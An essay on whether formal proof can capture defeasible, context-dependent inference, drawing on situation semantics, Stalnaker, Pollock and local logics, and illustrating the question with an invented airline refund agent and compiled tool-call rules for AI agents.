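# Whether formal proof can capture defeasible, context-dependent inference in rule systems for AI agents

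## Defeasible inference, background circumstances and formal proof

Defeasible inference is reasoning that makes a conclusion reasonable on the information given but does not guarantee it, so the reasoner may have to withdraw the conclusion on learning more. Formal proof seems to be the opposite. It is a finite series of steps, each permitted by a fixed rule, and in classical logic new information cannot invalidate it. Both are involved when people want guarantees about rules that hold only in normal circumstances. Most of the written policies that companies give AI agents contain such rules. These agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software, and companies now let them operate booking systems and payment services. A refund rule, for example, works in ordinary circumstances but can give the wrong result in ones its writers did not foresee. Logicians,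 philosophers and people who verify software disagree about whether proof can capture inferences from such rules, and about what a proof would then guarantee.

### Validity, consequence and proof

An argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are all true. Most logicians also require that this be due to the argument's form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* uses the step from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin" as an example that fails the second requirement. The step never leads from truth to falsehood, but seeing this requires knowing what the family words mean. A *consequence relation* is the relation between a set of premises and whatever follows from it in a given logic.

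Logicians define that relation in two ways. The first uses interpretations. An interpretation specifies a collection of things to talk about and which of them each non-logical word applies to. A conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Γ, written Γ ⊨ φ, if φ is true under every interpretation that makes all of Γ true. The second uses proofs, and Γ ⊢ φ means that φ can be reached from Γ by the rules of a stated system. Here is a small proof.

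1. Every bird flies. (premise)
2. Tweety is a bird. (premise)
3. If Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies. (from 1, putting Tweety in place of "every")
4. Tweety flies. (from 2 and 3: given "if A then B" and A, write B)

A program can check a formal proof by comparing each line with the rule it cites, without using the meanings of words such as "bird". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* sets out a system in which most rules come in pairs, one for introducing a logical word such as "and" or "every" into a line and one for removing it. A closing clause excludes anything the rules do not produce, so every derivation ends after finitely many steps. In first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", an argument has a derivation exactly when its conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes its premises true.

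According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence*, a formal proof can also model ordinary deductive reasoning, because it lays out the principles that take a reasoner from premises to conclusion. Asking whether proof can "capture" defeasible inference means asking whether anything can model that inference in the same way.

If someone adds premises to the argument about Tweety, each of its four lines still follows from the lines it cites, so the proof is still a proof. The general rule is called *weakening*. If Γ ⊢ φ and Γ′ contains everything in Γ, then Γ′ ⊢ φ. The standard demonstration checks the system's rules one at a time, and only the rules about arbitrary objects need extra care. A mathematician who has shown something of "an arbitrary number n" may generalise to all numbers only if no premise mentions n. If a new premise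 does mention n, the proof can use a fresh letter instead. Interpretations give the same result faster. An added premise can only rule out interpretations, so a conclusion that was true under all of the old ones is true under all that remain. A consequence relation is *monotonic* if adding premises never removes a conclusion.

The four-line proof stays correct even if we add premises that contradict its conclusion. If we add "Tweety is a penguin" and "No penguin flies", a second, equally correct proof concludes that Tweety does not fly. The premises are now contradictory, and classical logic allows any sentence to be derived from a contradiction. The sensible response is to give up a premise, presumably line 1. The four-line proof is still correct after that, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to believe that Tweety flies.

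### Inferences that can lose their support

Nobody who knows about penguins believes line 1. People believe that birds *usually* fly, and if all they know of Tweety is that she is a bird, they infer that she flies. This is the stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001). The inference is a good one, but they should retract it if they learn that Tweety is a penguin or a kiwi. Monotonicity fails here because adding a premise removes a conclusion.

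If we change line 1 of the classical proof to "Every bird that is not a penguin flies", the argument is valid only with the extra premise that Tweety is not a penguin, which the reasoner does not have. Kiwis and birds with broken wings would each require another exception and another premise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes one way to define a consequence relation that fits the bird example. A conclusion follows defeasibly if it is true in the most normal of the cases that make the premises true. Tweety flies in the most normal cases in which she is a bird, but not in the most normal cases in which she is a penguin. A new premise can therefore change which cases count as most normal. The classical definition doesn't allow for this change because it requires the conclusion to be true in every case that makes the premises true.

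When two defeasible rules support opposite conclusions, a reasoner needs a way to choose between them. In the Tweety example, the more specific rule takes priority. Every penguin is a bird, but not every bird is a penguin, so the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds. Lawyers often use a ranking instead, and let the higher-ranked or the later law prevail. The word "defeasible" comes from law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought it into philosophy around 1950, pointing out that a claim can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of some exceptional condition.

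The philosopher John Pollock gave the standard account of how such a failure comes about. A *defeater* is information that removes the support for a conclusion, and Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds with an example. Someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells him that some are not. Herbert's testimony is a *rebutting* defeater, since it is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. Next Simon, whom he trusts, tells him that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement is an *undercutting* defeater, a reason to think that Herbert's testimony is not a reliable guide to the colour of swans. Simon has not said what colour swans are, and Herbert may have been right by accident. But since Herbert's testimony no longer counts against the original conclusion, that conclusion is supported again.

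### Two ways of depending on context

Writers call inferences like these "context-dependent", but the term covers two kinds of dependence that should be distinguished. In the case of Tweety, adding a premise defeats the conclusion. But an inference can also depend on a circumstance that no premise mentions, and that circumstance can fail to hold even if no premise is added.

Pollock gives another example. Two people stand in a courtyard between two clock towers, and one asks the other whether the clocks agree. The other looks at the first clock, which reads 2:45, then turns around, sees that the second also reads 2:45, and answers that they do. He could not see both clocks at once, so his answer is good only if the first clock did not jump while his back was turned. He probably never considered that possibility. If the clock did jump, he has gone wrong even though his premises are the same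 and he has learned nothing new.

A *background circumstance* is a fact on which the goodness of an inference or a rule depends, whether or not anyone has stated it. It is *unarticulated* if no premise, rule or part of the sentence represents it. The steadiness of the clock is an unarticulated background circumstance. Both kinds of context dependence are involved when somebody notices such a circumstance. If a passer-by remarks that the first clock has been skipping about all morning, the circumstance becomes a premise, which works as an undercutting defeater.

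Whether such circumstances can always be stated in advance is disputed. Pollock thinks that people who cite a reason commonly leave out background premises, and he recommends that a theory of reasoning restore them and state every reason in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing laws of nature that have exceptions, gives grounds for doubting that anyone could do so completely. To be usable in deduction, such a law would have to list every relevant condition, but nobody has yet encountered some of the exceptions, and people may not even be able to imagine them.

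### An airline agent and its record

The following example is invented. An airline's agent handles cancellations under two rules:

- r1: if the customer asks to cancel within 24 hours of booking, refund the ticket.
- r2: if the customer has flown part of the ticket, do not refund it.

The airline ranks r2 above r1. A customer books a two-leg trip at 9 a.m. and asks to cancel it at 6 p.m. The booking record shows an unused ticket, so only r1 applies and the agent concludes that it should pay. If the record had shown that she flew the first leg at noon, r2 would also have applied, and it would have prevailed because it ranks higher. This example has the same structure as the Tweety example, with a ranking in place of specificity and the flown leg as a rebutting defeater.

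Now suppose that she did fly at noon, but the airport has not yet passed on its boarding data. The record still shows an unused ticket, so the agent has the same premises as in the first case, reaches the same conclusion, and pays out money it should have kept. Both rules rely on the circumstance that the booking record is up to date, but neither mentions it. Switching to a non-monotonic logic would not help by itself, because any consequence relation, monotonic or not, assigns the same conclusions to the same premises. A notice that the link to the airport has been down since eleven would help. It undercuts the inference by removing the reason for trusting the record, though it is no evidence that this customer flew.

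Real policies look much like this. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite for customer-service agents, includes an airline policy under which the agent must hand the customer over to a human if any portion of the flight has been flown. Otherwise, the agent may cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, or on any of three other grounds. The agent must check these conditions because, as the policy warns, the booking software does not. The policy specifies one background circumstance, the current date and time, but makes no provision for a database that is out of date about which flights have flown.

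*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) shows how much an agent's success can depend on the record it works from. In the experiment, agents carried out multi-step projects in which the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and ordered others redone. The researchers varied how the agent received the current state of the project. With one large model, its step-by-step reasoning switched off, agents with only the conversation got 38% of the projects entirely right. An accurate checklist, shown at every turn, raised this to 55%. When a separate program also told the agent at each turn what the state implied and refused any action the state ruled out, agents got 98% right. Such a program does not need the model to obey it, but the paper describes enforcement as "bounded by the correctness of its state", which is the same problem as the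 airline's unstated circumstance.

### Rule systems and three questions about them

A *rule system* for an agent is the set of explicit rules, exceptions and priorities that its operators intend to govern what it does. It may be a written policy that the language model reads, like the airline policy above. It may be a set of tool-call rules that a separate program applies to each action the model proposes, before the action takes effect. Or it may be a set of norms (obligations and prohibitions) that developers write into the program that selects the agent's actions.

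Several groups now produce tool-call rules from written policies automatically. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* presents a pipeline that translates prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a formal policy language. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler whose rules each name some tools, a condition, and the sentence of the policy that the rule came from. A prohibition blocks the tool while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks the tool until its condition holds. The choice matters when information is missing. Written as a prohibition on refunding flown tickets, r2 would let a refund through if the boarding data were simply absent. Written as a precondition that the data show an unused ticket, it would hold the refund back. (Neither version helps if the data are present and out of date.)

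Three different questions arise about any such system, and a good answer to one is easily taken for an answer to another.

Whether a conclusion follows from the rules is a question about a consequence relation, and formal methods work best on such questions. In one of the compilations that Yu and colleagues report, the instruction to authenticate the customer first became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication had happened, including the two lookup tools that perform it. It follows from that rule that no conversation can progress, and a mechanical comparison of tool names was enough to discover this.

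A well-formed rule can still fail to express what its writers meant. A telecom company's policy said to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the same compiler turned this into a ban on sending a request *while* a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule passed the structural checks. The researchers caught the error by replaying recorded conversations, where the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. They state explicitly that their structural checks do not establish that a condition means what the clause means.

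On the *τ²-Bench* airline tasks, 66.3% of an unguarded agent's calls that changed the database broke the policy, compared with 2.6% when the compiled rules were in force. These figures count breaches of the policy as the researchers had encoded it. A more lenient reading of the clause on customer confirmation lowers the first figure to 36.8%, so even measuring whether an agent follows the rules requires first deciding what the rules mean.

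An unarticulated circumstance such as the stale record fits awkwardly among these questions. The refund follows from r1 and the record. If "flown" in r2 means "flown according to the record", the agent has complied, but r2 fails to express what the airline meant. If it means that the customer was actually on the aeroplane, r2 expresses the airline's meaning well enough, but the agent has broken it. Either way, the airline has lost the money, and a proof that the refund follows from the rules and the record would have been correct.

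There are five main views of what formal proof can do with inferences like the agent's:

- Good inference rests on circumstances no premise states: on this view, which draws on situation theory, the agent reasons well as long as it is in fact in a situation where the record is current, whether or not it represents that fact.
- The circumstances can be stated and classical proof kept: write "the record is up to date" in as a premise, and the argument becomes an ordinary valid one whose premises somebody has to check.
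- Logic must let conclusions be withdrawn: the consequence relation itself should give up monotonicity, as it does in default logic and defeasible logic.
- Good inferences come before any logic: people already treat the step from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" as good because of what the words mean, and logical vocabulary only makes such commitments explicit.
- No list of circumstances is complete: however many exceptions the airline writes down, someone can describe a further case in which the rule should not apply.

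## The view that good inference rests on circumstances no premise states

On one view, an agent can reason well by relying on a circumstance it cannot represent, as long as the circumstance holds. Cavedon (1995), in *A Channel Theoretic Approach to Conditional Reasoning*, calls this *situated reasoning*, because some of the relevant information need never become explicit. On this view, when the airline's agent pays a refund because of a stale booking record, the fault need not be a missing premise that the record is current.

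The best-known defenders of this view are the logician Jon Barwise and the philosopher John Perry. In *Situations and Attitudes* (1983), they argued that meaning arises from how living things interact with their surroundings, and that more information is in the world, and less in the head, than philosophers had assumed.

### Situations, types and constraints

In situation semantics, a *situation* is a limited part of the world, in which things have properties and stand in relations. Akman's *Situated Semantics* shows why the limits matter with an example of two card games. Alice is playing Bob, and across town Carol is playing David. Elwood is watching Alice and Bob, but he mistakes Alice for Carol and mutters that Carol has the ace of clubs. If Carol does hold the ace of clubs in her own game, his remark is true on a classical theory, which evaluates it against the whole world, but false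 in situation semantics, because he was talking about the game in front of him, although he never said so.

Situations are also partial, meaning each leaves most questions open. A situation in which Bob is angry may leave open whether he is shouting. So "Bob is angry" and "Bob is angry, and he is either shouting or not shouting" can describe different situations, though classical logic treats them as equivalent.

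A *type* is something that several situations have in common, for example that someone in them is kissing someone. A *constraint* is a relation between types. Type E *involves* type E′ if every actual event of type E is part of an actual event of type E′. Kissing involves touching, so whenever Jonny kisses Melanie, he is also touching her. A creature attuned to a constraint can use it to learn about the wider world from a small part of it, even if the creature can't state the constraint. For example, smoking buildings involve something burning inside, so a passer-by who sees smoke pouring from a lumber yard can learn that something in the yard is on fire, but not which thing.

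Some constraints hold necessarily, like the one about kissing. Others are natural laws, or conventions that people can violate, as when a girl teases her brother by saying "Here's a cookie" when she has none. Constraints of any of these kinds can also be *conditional*, meaning they hold only under certain background conditions. Barwise and Perry think that most of the constraints people and animals rely on are conditional.

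Their main example is a bird that has to tell whether it can fly straight to something it sees. While birds were evolving, seeing a thing meant that there was a clear path to it. Then people invented windows. Let us use three letters:

- E: the bird sees an object.
- P: there is a clear path from the bird to the object.
- N: there are no large panes of glass about.

The simple constraint C, that E involves P, no longer holds everywhere. The longer constraint C + N, that E and N together involve P, does hold. Barwise and Perry write the conditional constraint as C | N and count it as factual exactly when C + N is factual. The bird is attuned to C and has no notion of N, but away from windows it forms the same correct expectations from C as it would from C + N. Barwise and Perry write that as long as we stay in the right surroundings, "we needn't be aware of the conditions at all". Near a window,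 the bird forms its expectation in the same way and gets misinformation.

This is an attractive account of how creatures with small brains make inferences. A vulture that sees a lion eating can conclude that there is something nourishing over there. The conclusion would fail if somebody discovered a poison that harmed vultures and not lions, but the vulture doesn't need a belief about undiscovered poisons. The account also offers a natural explanation of breakdowns. Barwise and Perry say that when a telephone is out of order, the usual constraints don't apply to it, though nobody has broken a law of nature or a convention.

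The airline's case has the same structure. Let C be the constraint that a ticket the record shows as unused is in fact unused, and let N be the condition that the airport's boarding data are getting through. The agent relies on C, but only the conditional constraint C | N is factual.

A reasoner cannot always chain such steps together. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that information passes along a chain. If we can learn from a vet's remark how an X-ray looks, and from the look of the X-ray that an animal's leg is broken, then we can learn from the remark that the leg is broken. For unconditional constraints, this means that involvement is transitive, which is plausible enough. When the constraints are conditional, the combined step holds only where both sets of conditions hold, and Barwise and Perry point out that they may never hold together. They imagine one constraint that applies until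 midnight at the end of 1999 and another that applies from that instant on. A creature might reasonably exploit either constraint, but it could hardly combine them, since they never apply at the same time.

Formal proof depends on chaining. In the proof about Tweety, the last line followed from two earlier ones, and nobody had to check whether those two held under compatible conditions. If each step rests on unstated conditions, that check becomes necessary.

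Cavedon ran into this problem in channel theory, Barwise and Jerry Seligman's successor to situation theory. Channel theory later led to local logics, which are sets of inference patterns paired with the situations in which they hold. A channel models a regularity that allows for exceptions. Cavedon found that Barwise and Seligman's operations for combining channels allowed unacceptable cases of transitivity and monotonicity because they took no account of each channel's background conditions. He kept these conditions out of the individual channels, as situated reasoning requires, and encoded them in an ordering over the whole collection of channels. This removed the bad inferences, and the logic he built on the ordering for statements like "birds fly" gives priority to the more specific rule. This is a success for the view, but to get a usable logic, Cavedon himself had to add back the circumstances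 that each regularity leaves out.

### What Barwise claimed about proof

Barwise and Perry's book doesn't argue that formal proof cannot model ordinary inference. In the preface, they call the view of logic that descends from Frege, Russell and Tarski "completely inappropriate" for many of the uses philosophers, linguists and computer scientists had made of it. But their complaint is about the meaning of sentences in natural languages. They list the technical notions that may have distorted the study of meaning, from logical form and quantifiers to possible worlds, and the list doesn't include proof. They also say they want to keep the methods of model theory, the branch of logic that studies interpretations.

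They also use proof themselves. The chapter on constraints defines its terms in set theory and then derives results, including that if a constraint is factual, no factual event can rule out another factual event with respect to it. The proof is ordinary mathematics, and it concerns the sort of regularity that birds and vultures rely on without knowing it.

A biographical article, *Jon Barwise*, quotes Barwise as wanting to understand meaning and inference within a general theory of information, one that goes "outside the realm of sentences and relations between sentences". He continued this project in papers such as *Information and circumstance* (1986), which he republished in *The Situation in Logic* (1989) with others on conditionals and the language of thought. If inference is partly a matter of how one situation carries information about another, then a formal proof, which relates sentences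 to sentences, cannot fully account for it. This fits the examples of the bird, which does well without a derivation, and the agent with the stale record, which does badly even though its derivation is correct. But it doesn't follow that the relations between situations are beyond proof, and there is no reason to attribute that view to Barwise.

### "It is raining"

Perry found a related phenomenon in ordinary speech. In an essay for Aliseda, van Glabbeek and Westerstahl's collection *Computing Natural Language* (1998), he compares "It is raining" with "It is raining here". In many conversations the two would convey the same thing, but only the longer sentence contains a word, "here", that stands for a place.

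Suppose a woman is on the phone with a relative in another town, where there has been a drought. She turns to her family and says, "It is raining." Her family understand from what they know of her situation that she means it is raining where the relative is. Perry calls that place an *unarticulated constituent* of what she says. It is a constituent because rain always falls somewhere, so what she says cannot be true or false without a place. It is unarticulated because no part of the sentence designates it.

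Perry separates this from other ways people rely on context. When a teenager at a camp is asked who wants sauerkraut and shouts "Ich!", knowing whether the camp is in Frankfurt or San Francisco helps a listener tell an eager German from a disgusted American. In that case, context settles which word was said. With "here", the listener already knows the word and uses its meaning to identify a place, but "It is raining" contains no word that refers to a place.

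The philosopher Jason Stanley argued that nothing is missing from the sentence "it rains", because its grammatical structure contains an unpronounced variable for a place, and context gives that variable a value. His evidence comes from sentences like "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains." People can hear this as saying that each time, it rains wherever John is, so the place changes with the occasion. Stanley argued that this is possible only if the sentence contains a variable for "every time" to control, as "every number" controls the letter in "every number n is smaller than n + 1". If the longer sentence contains a place variable, the simplest hypothesis is that "it rains" also has one when it stands alone.

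François Recanati, another philosopher of language, replied that the phrase about John's cigarettes could itself add a place to what the rest of the sentence describes, so "it rains" need not have one on its own. He also described a case in which the speaker has no particular place in mind. After a long drought, people have put rain detectors all over a territory, and a bell rings in the weather office if any of them detects rain. The weatherman hears the bell and shouts, "It's raining!" He seems to have said only that it is raining somewhere. A defender of Stanley can answer that the variable then stands for the whole territory. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore objected that Stanley's test finds too many variables. Because one can say "Everywhere I go, two and two make four", the test would put a hidden variable for place even in statements of arithmetic, where nobody wants one.

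I don't think the outcome matters as much to the airline as it may seem to.

The place is part of what the woman on the telephone claims, so if the relative's town is dry, she has said something false. But someone who reads the record and says "This customer hasn't flown" is not claiming that the link to the airport works, even though the link is a reason to trust the record. A hidden variable could carry a place or a time zone, and people who translate written rules into logic should look for such variables. But it would not carry the condition of the link, and it would not help with the bird, which has no sentences to contain a variable. So even if Stanley is entirely right about rain, that is no objection to conditional constraints.

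### Reasonable inference without entailment

In conversation, too, a whole inference can rest on something unstated. In *Indicative Conditionals* (1975), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker discussed an argument about a murder: either the butler or the gardener did it, so if the butler didn't, the gardener did. The argument sounds compelling. But if the premise entails the conclusion, then so does the stronger premise "The butler did it", and nobody would accept "The butler did it; therefore, if he didn't, the gardener did."

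Stalnaker's solution is to distinguish entailment from reasonable inference. Premises *entail* a conclusion if the argument is valid. An inference is *reasonable* if, in every context where someone could appropriately assert or suppose the premises, nobody can accept them without being committed to the conclusion. Entailment holds between propositions, whereas reasonable inference holds between acts of asserting and supposing, which take place in a context. Stalnaker represents this context as a *context set*, the set of possible worlds that the speakers' shared assumptions leave open.

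A small case shows how the two relations differ. Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty. There are then three possible worlds: the butler did it in b, the gardener in g, and the cook in c. On Stalnaker's analysis, "if A, then B" is true in a world if B is true in the most similar world where A is true. He adds that when people evaluate an ordinary conditional from a world in the context set, the most similar world where A is true must also be in the set, if the set contains such a world.

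Before anyone speaks, all three worlds are open. The premise "the butler or the gardener did it" is true in b. But the most similar world to b in which the butler is innocent might be c, where the gardener is innocent too, and then the conditional is false in b. So the premise does not entail the conditional.

Now someone asserts the premise and the others accept it, which removes c from the context set. The conditional is true in g because the butler is innocent and the gardener guilty. It is also true in b, because the most similar world with an innocent butler now has to be g. Anyone who has accepted the premise is therefore committed to the conclusion.

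The argument works only if g is an open possibility. Stalnaker ensures this with a rule that "A or B" is appropriate only when the conversation leaves open that either could be true without the other. If everyone already knew that the butler did it, saying "the butler or the gardener" would be misleading, and the reasoning above would fail. The inference is good because of a fact about the conversation that neither the premise nor the conclusion states.

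Stalnaker then shows what happens when someone treats reasonable inferences as entailments. During an air raid, a man reasons, "Either I will be killed or I won't. Suppose I will. Then I will be killed even if I take precautions, so they are ineffective. Suppose I won't. Then I won't be killed even if I take none, so they are unnecessary. Either way, precautions are pointless." According to Stalnaker, each half of this is reasonable for someone in a position to accept its supposition. The mistake is in the last step, which argues by cases. Arguing by cases is sound when each case entails its conclusion, but here each conclusion is reasonable only in the context its own supposition creates, and the man combines them outside those contexts. Standard systems of formal proof include argument by cases, so adding reasonable inferences to such a system requires changing some of its other rules.

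Stalnaker held this view without being sceptical about formal methods. He wrote the paper partly to show that theories of context can be as mathematically precise as theories of syntax. Its appendix defines reasonable inference for any formal language that comes with a set of contexts and rules for changing them.

Stalnaker's background differs from Barwise and Perry's. A context set records what the speakers take for granted, or pretend to, and they may be wrong. If the airline's staff all take it for granted that the record is current, then the step to "she hasn't flown" can be reasonable by Stalnaker's standard even on the day the link is down, while by Barwise and Perry's standard it produces misinformation. Stalnaker's account suits the question of whether a reasoner is being sensible, but an airline that wants its money also needs to know whether the link is working.

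### Machines that know things without storing them

Rosenschein and Kaelbling, two computer scientists who worked on robots in the 1980s, turned the idea into a way of designing machines. Cavedon cites Rosenschein for the point that the content of an agent's internal states can't be separated from how the agent is placed in its environment. Rosenschein and Kaelbling make this exact by defining a machine in state s as *knowing* p if p holds in every state of the environment compatible with the machine's being in s.

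The machine need not store a formula that expresses p, or any formulas at all. Its state might be a single switch. The designer uses proof to work out what the machine knows, starting from assumptions about the environment and about how the machine responds to it.

Here is an invented example, with the booking record as the sensor. A simple refund machine has two internal states, U when the record shows an unused ticket and F when it shows a flown one. The record starts out as "unused" and changes only when boarding data arrive. Two facts about the environment matter, which gives four possibilities:

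| Environment state | Has the customer flown? | Is the airport link up? | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | no | yes | U |
| e2 | yes | yes | F |
| e3 | no | no | U |
| e4 | yes | no | U |

The designer first assumes that the link is always up, which leaves only e1 and e2. State U is compatible only with e1, in which the customer has not flown, so a machine in state U knows that she has not flown. By the same reasoning, a machine in state F knows that she has. The designer can conclude that the machine will pay only customers with unused tickets.

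Without the assumption about the link, state U is compatible with e1, e3 and e4. The customer has flown in e4, so a machine in state U no longer knows that she hasn't. State F is still compatible only with e2, so the other knowledge claim still holds. The machine has not changed, but the designer has learned that it can still safely refuse refunds in state F, and that paying them in state U depends on the link.

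One remedy is to add a lamp that is lit when the link is up, and to let the machine pay only if the record shows an unused ticket and the lamp is lit. Only e1 fits that combination, so the machine again knows that the customer has not flown. The designer no longer has to assume that the link is up, but now has to assume that the lamp, a simple run-time monitor, works.

"Knows" has a thin meaning here. If p holds in all the compatible states, so does everything p entails, and the machine therefore knows every consequence of what it knows, however remote or useless. The claims are also only as reliable as the list of environment states. Suppose gate staff scan the wrong boarding pass, so that the record shows a flown ticket for a customer who is still at home. This is a fifth state, compatible with F, and it defeats the claim that had survived. The designer's proof could not have revealed this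 state because it covered only the original four.

The method also suits some parts of an AI agent better than others. A separate program that applies tool-call rules to the agent's actions may have few enough states for a designer to work through in this way. It is far harder to say which states of the world are compatible with a given internal state of the language model that proposes the actions.

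### McCarthy's complaint

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote *Logic and ordinary language* (1982), a note on the opening of Barwise and Perry's book, which he had read before publication. He complained that they seemed to ignore the rules that determine the consequences of events, as he thought most philosophers and linguists did. In his view, they put all their effort into translating English into a formalism and did not ask whether the conclusions people ordinarily draw would then follow in it.

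McCarthy gave examples of what he wanted to formalize. When someone moves a block from A to B, it is no longer at A and is now at B. A person comes to know a fact when he hears it and stops knowing it when he forgets it. If someone he trusts tells him something, he comes to believe it. The answers to a reading comprehension test should follow formally from a formal version of the story. McCarthy also thought that first-order logic could express any fact that people can put into ordinary language or store in their brains, and that a predicate, true(statement, situation), could handle whatever Barwise and Perry meant by situations.

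He said he was judging by the first chapter, and the published book meets part of his complaint. Its chapter on constraints includes rules about what follows from events, such as that getting hit by a rock involves getting hurt, or that a tossed coin lands either heads or tails. But Barwise and Perry describe their treatment of conditional constraints as a sketch. It defines what it is for a conditional constraint to hold, but gives no method for working out, from a description of what has happened, which conditions hold afterwards. Suppose the airline learns that the link failed at eleven and came back at two. Which records are now reliable depends on whether the airport resends the data it could not deliver. This is a question about the consequences of events, which the definition of C | N doesn't answer.

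Cavedon's later work offers a partial answer. He applies channel theory to planning, where countless things can prevent an action from having its usual effect. He proposes treating this as reasoning with approximate regularities that hold within a limited context, rather than as reasoning from incomplete information. That may well be a better description of what people do, but the reasoner, or someone on its behalf, must still notice when it has left the context.

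The situated view helps the person who decides where an agent will work and what sensors it will have, but it doesn't help the agent. The agent is in the same internal state whether its record is current or stale, so it can't act on the difference.

On this view, an agent's own premises need not state the circumstances on which its inferences depend. The refund machine had no premises, yet it knew what it needed to know while the link was up. A theorist can still prove things about those circumstances, and Rosenschein and Kaelbling's method relies on such proofs. In the designer's proof, "the link is up" is an ordinary premise of a classical argument, and the conclusion no longer follows without it, as can happen when any classical argument loses a premise.

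## The view that the circumstances can be stated and classical proof kept

The designer of the refund machine added "the link is up" to the proof as a premise and then reasoned classically. Defenders of a second view recommend doing this with every defeasible inference. They hold that "The record shows an unused ticket, so she hasn't flown" is a classical argument with an unstated premise, and that stating the premise removes the need for a new logic.

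### Arguments with a missing premise

Logic teachers have long treated incomplete arguments this way. "Socrates is human, so he is mortal" isn't valid as it stands, but the speaker is obviously relying on "All humans are mortal", and the argument becomes valid when we add that sentence. Such an argument is an *enthymeme*. (Aristotle used the word for arguments from likelihoods and signs, many of which are defeasible. The sense of an argument with a suppressed premise came later.)

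Here is the airline's inference with its premise restored:

1. If the record shows an unused ticket and the airport link is up, the customer has not flown.
2. The record shows an unused ticket.
3. The link is up.
4. The customer has not flown. (from 1, 2 and 3)

When the airline learns from a notice that the link has been down since eleven, it removes line 3, and line 4 no longer follows from the remaining lines. This doesn't violate monotonicity, because the airline has removed a premise. If no notice arrives, line 3 is false without anyone knowing it, and the argument is valid but has a false premise. This is a familiar kind of error, and the airline at least knows which line it should have checked.

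Israel (1980), in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?*, argued that the motivation for non-monotonic logic came from confusing questions about proof with questions about knowledge. Whether line 4 follows from the first three lines is a question about proof, but a consequence relation was never meant to settle whether the airline should go on believing line 3, which is a question about knowledge. Loui, in *An Essay on Epistemological Foundations*, took Israel's complaint to be that AI researchers had misconceived the rules by which people form and revise beliefs, and followed up his suggestion that they look to the philosophy of science for better ones.

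The missing-premise reading risks being too easy. Adding "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid, even "The moon is full, so pay the refund". A restored premise is useful only if somebody has a separate reason to believe it, and preferably a way to check it. A premise that covers more possible failures tends to be harder to check. "The record is right about this customer" covers everything that could go wrong, but the only sure way to check it is to find out whether she flew, which is what the airline was using the record to establish, whereas "The link is up" is easy to check but covers only one kind of failure.

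The agent may also have no information about the link. From lines 1 and 2 alone, classical logic yields neither "she has flown" nor "she has not". The agent can then refuse to act, or it can assume line 3 until it finds evidence against it. Most people would assume line 3. Israel can call this a decision about what to believe, but someone still has to make that decision.

### Local logics

In *Information Flow*, Barwise and Seligman developed a mathematical theory with a definite place for the unstated circumstance. It starts from a *classification*, which consists of particular things (*tokens*), *types*, and a relation that specifies which tokens are of which types. Their running example is Judith's flashlight. A token is the flashlight at a given instant, and the types might be ON, for the switch, and LIT, for the bulb.

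A *constraint* G ⊢ D has a set of types on each side. It holds if every token that is of all the types in G is of at least one of the types in D. If D contains a single type, the constraint is an ordinary inference from premises to a conclusion. If D is empty, the constraint means that no token is of all the types in G, because no token can be of a type in D.

A *local logic* consists of a classification, a set of constraints, and a set of *normal* tokens, which must satisfy every constraint. Other tokens may break the constraints. The logic is *sound* if every token is normal, and *complete* if its constraints include everything that holds of all the normal tokens.

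We can make this more concrete by listing the states a flashlight can be in and treating each type as a set of states. Bodanza and Tohmé (2004), in *Local Logics, Non-monotonicity and Defeasible Argumentation*, define a *background condition* as a condition that picks out some of the states, which then form a smaller space with a logic of its own. Premises G yield conclusions D relative to a background condition B exactly when every state that satisfies B and all of G satisfies at least one member of D. In symbols:

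B ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ⊆ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₘ

If the bulb is lit exactly when the switch is on and the battery is charged, four of the eight combinations of switch, battery and bulb are possible.

| State | Switch | Battery | Bulb |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | on | charged | lit |
| s2 | on | flat | unlit |
| s3 | off | charged | unlit |
| s4 | off | flat | unlit |

The inference from "the switch is on" to "the bulb is lit" does not hold across all four states, because in s2 the switch is on and the bulb is unlit. The condition that the battery is charged leaves only s1 and s3. Of these two, the switch is on only in s1, where the bulb is lit, so the inference holds relative to that condition.

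This is close to the missing-premise reading, because B appears in the formula on the same side as the premises and in the same way. "On, so lit" holds relative to the charged states for the same reason that "on and charged, so lit" holds over all four, and the same is true of any background condition. A theorist who has a type for the condition can therefore always make it explicit. Judith, who perhaps thinks of her flashlight only in terms of its switch and its bulb, has no such type. She can't write the condition down, but she can rely on it, as the bird relies on there being no windows around.

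### Why weakening survives

If we add the premise that the battery is flat, "on" and "flat" still yield "lit" relative to the charged states. No charged state has a flat battery, so no state satisfies all the premises and none can be a counterexample. The inference therefore holds vacuously, and weakening is preserved. But "on" and "flat" also yield "unlit" and every other conclusion in this logic, and the constraint with these premises and nothing on its right-hand side holds too.

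Bodanza and Tohmé use the same flashlight and describe weakening as violated. They get this result by counting flashlights with flat batteries, which the restricted logic leaves out. Including those flashlights brings back all four states, under which "on, so lit" was never a constraint, so an added premise has nothing to remove. Barwise and Seligman insist that weakening is valid as long as one stays with a single analysis of the flashlight.

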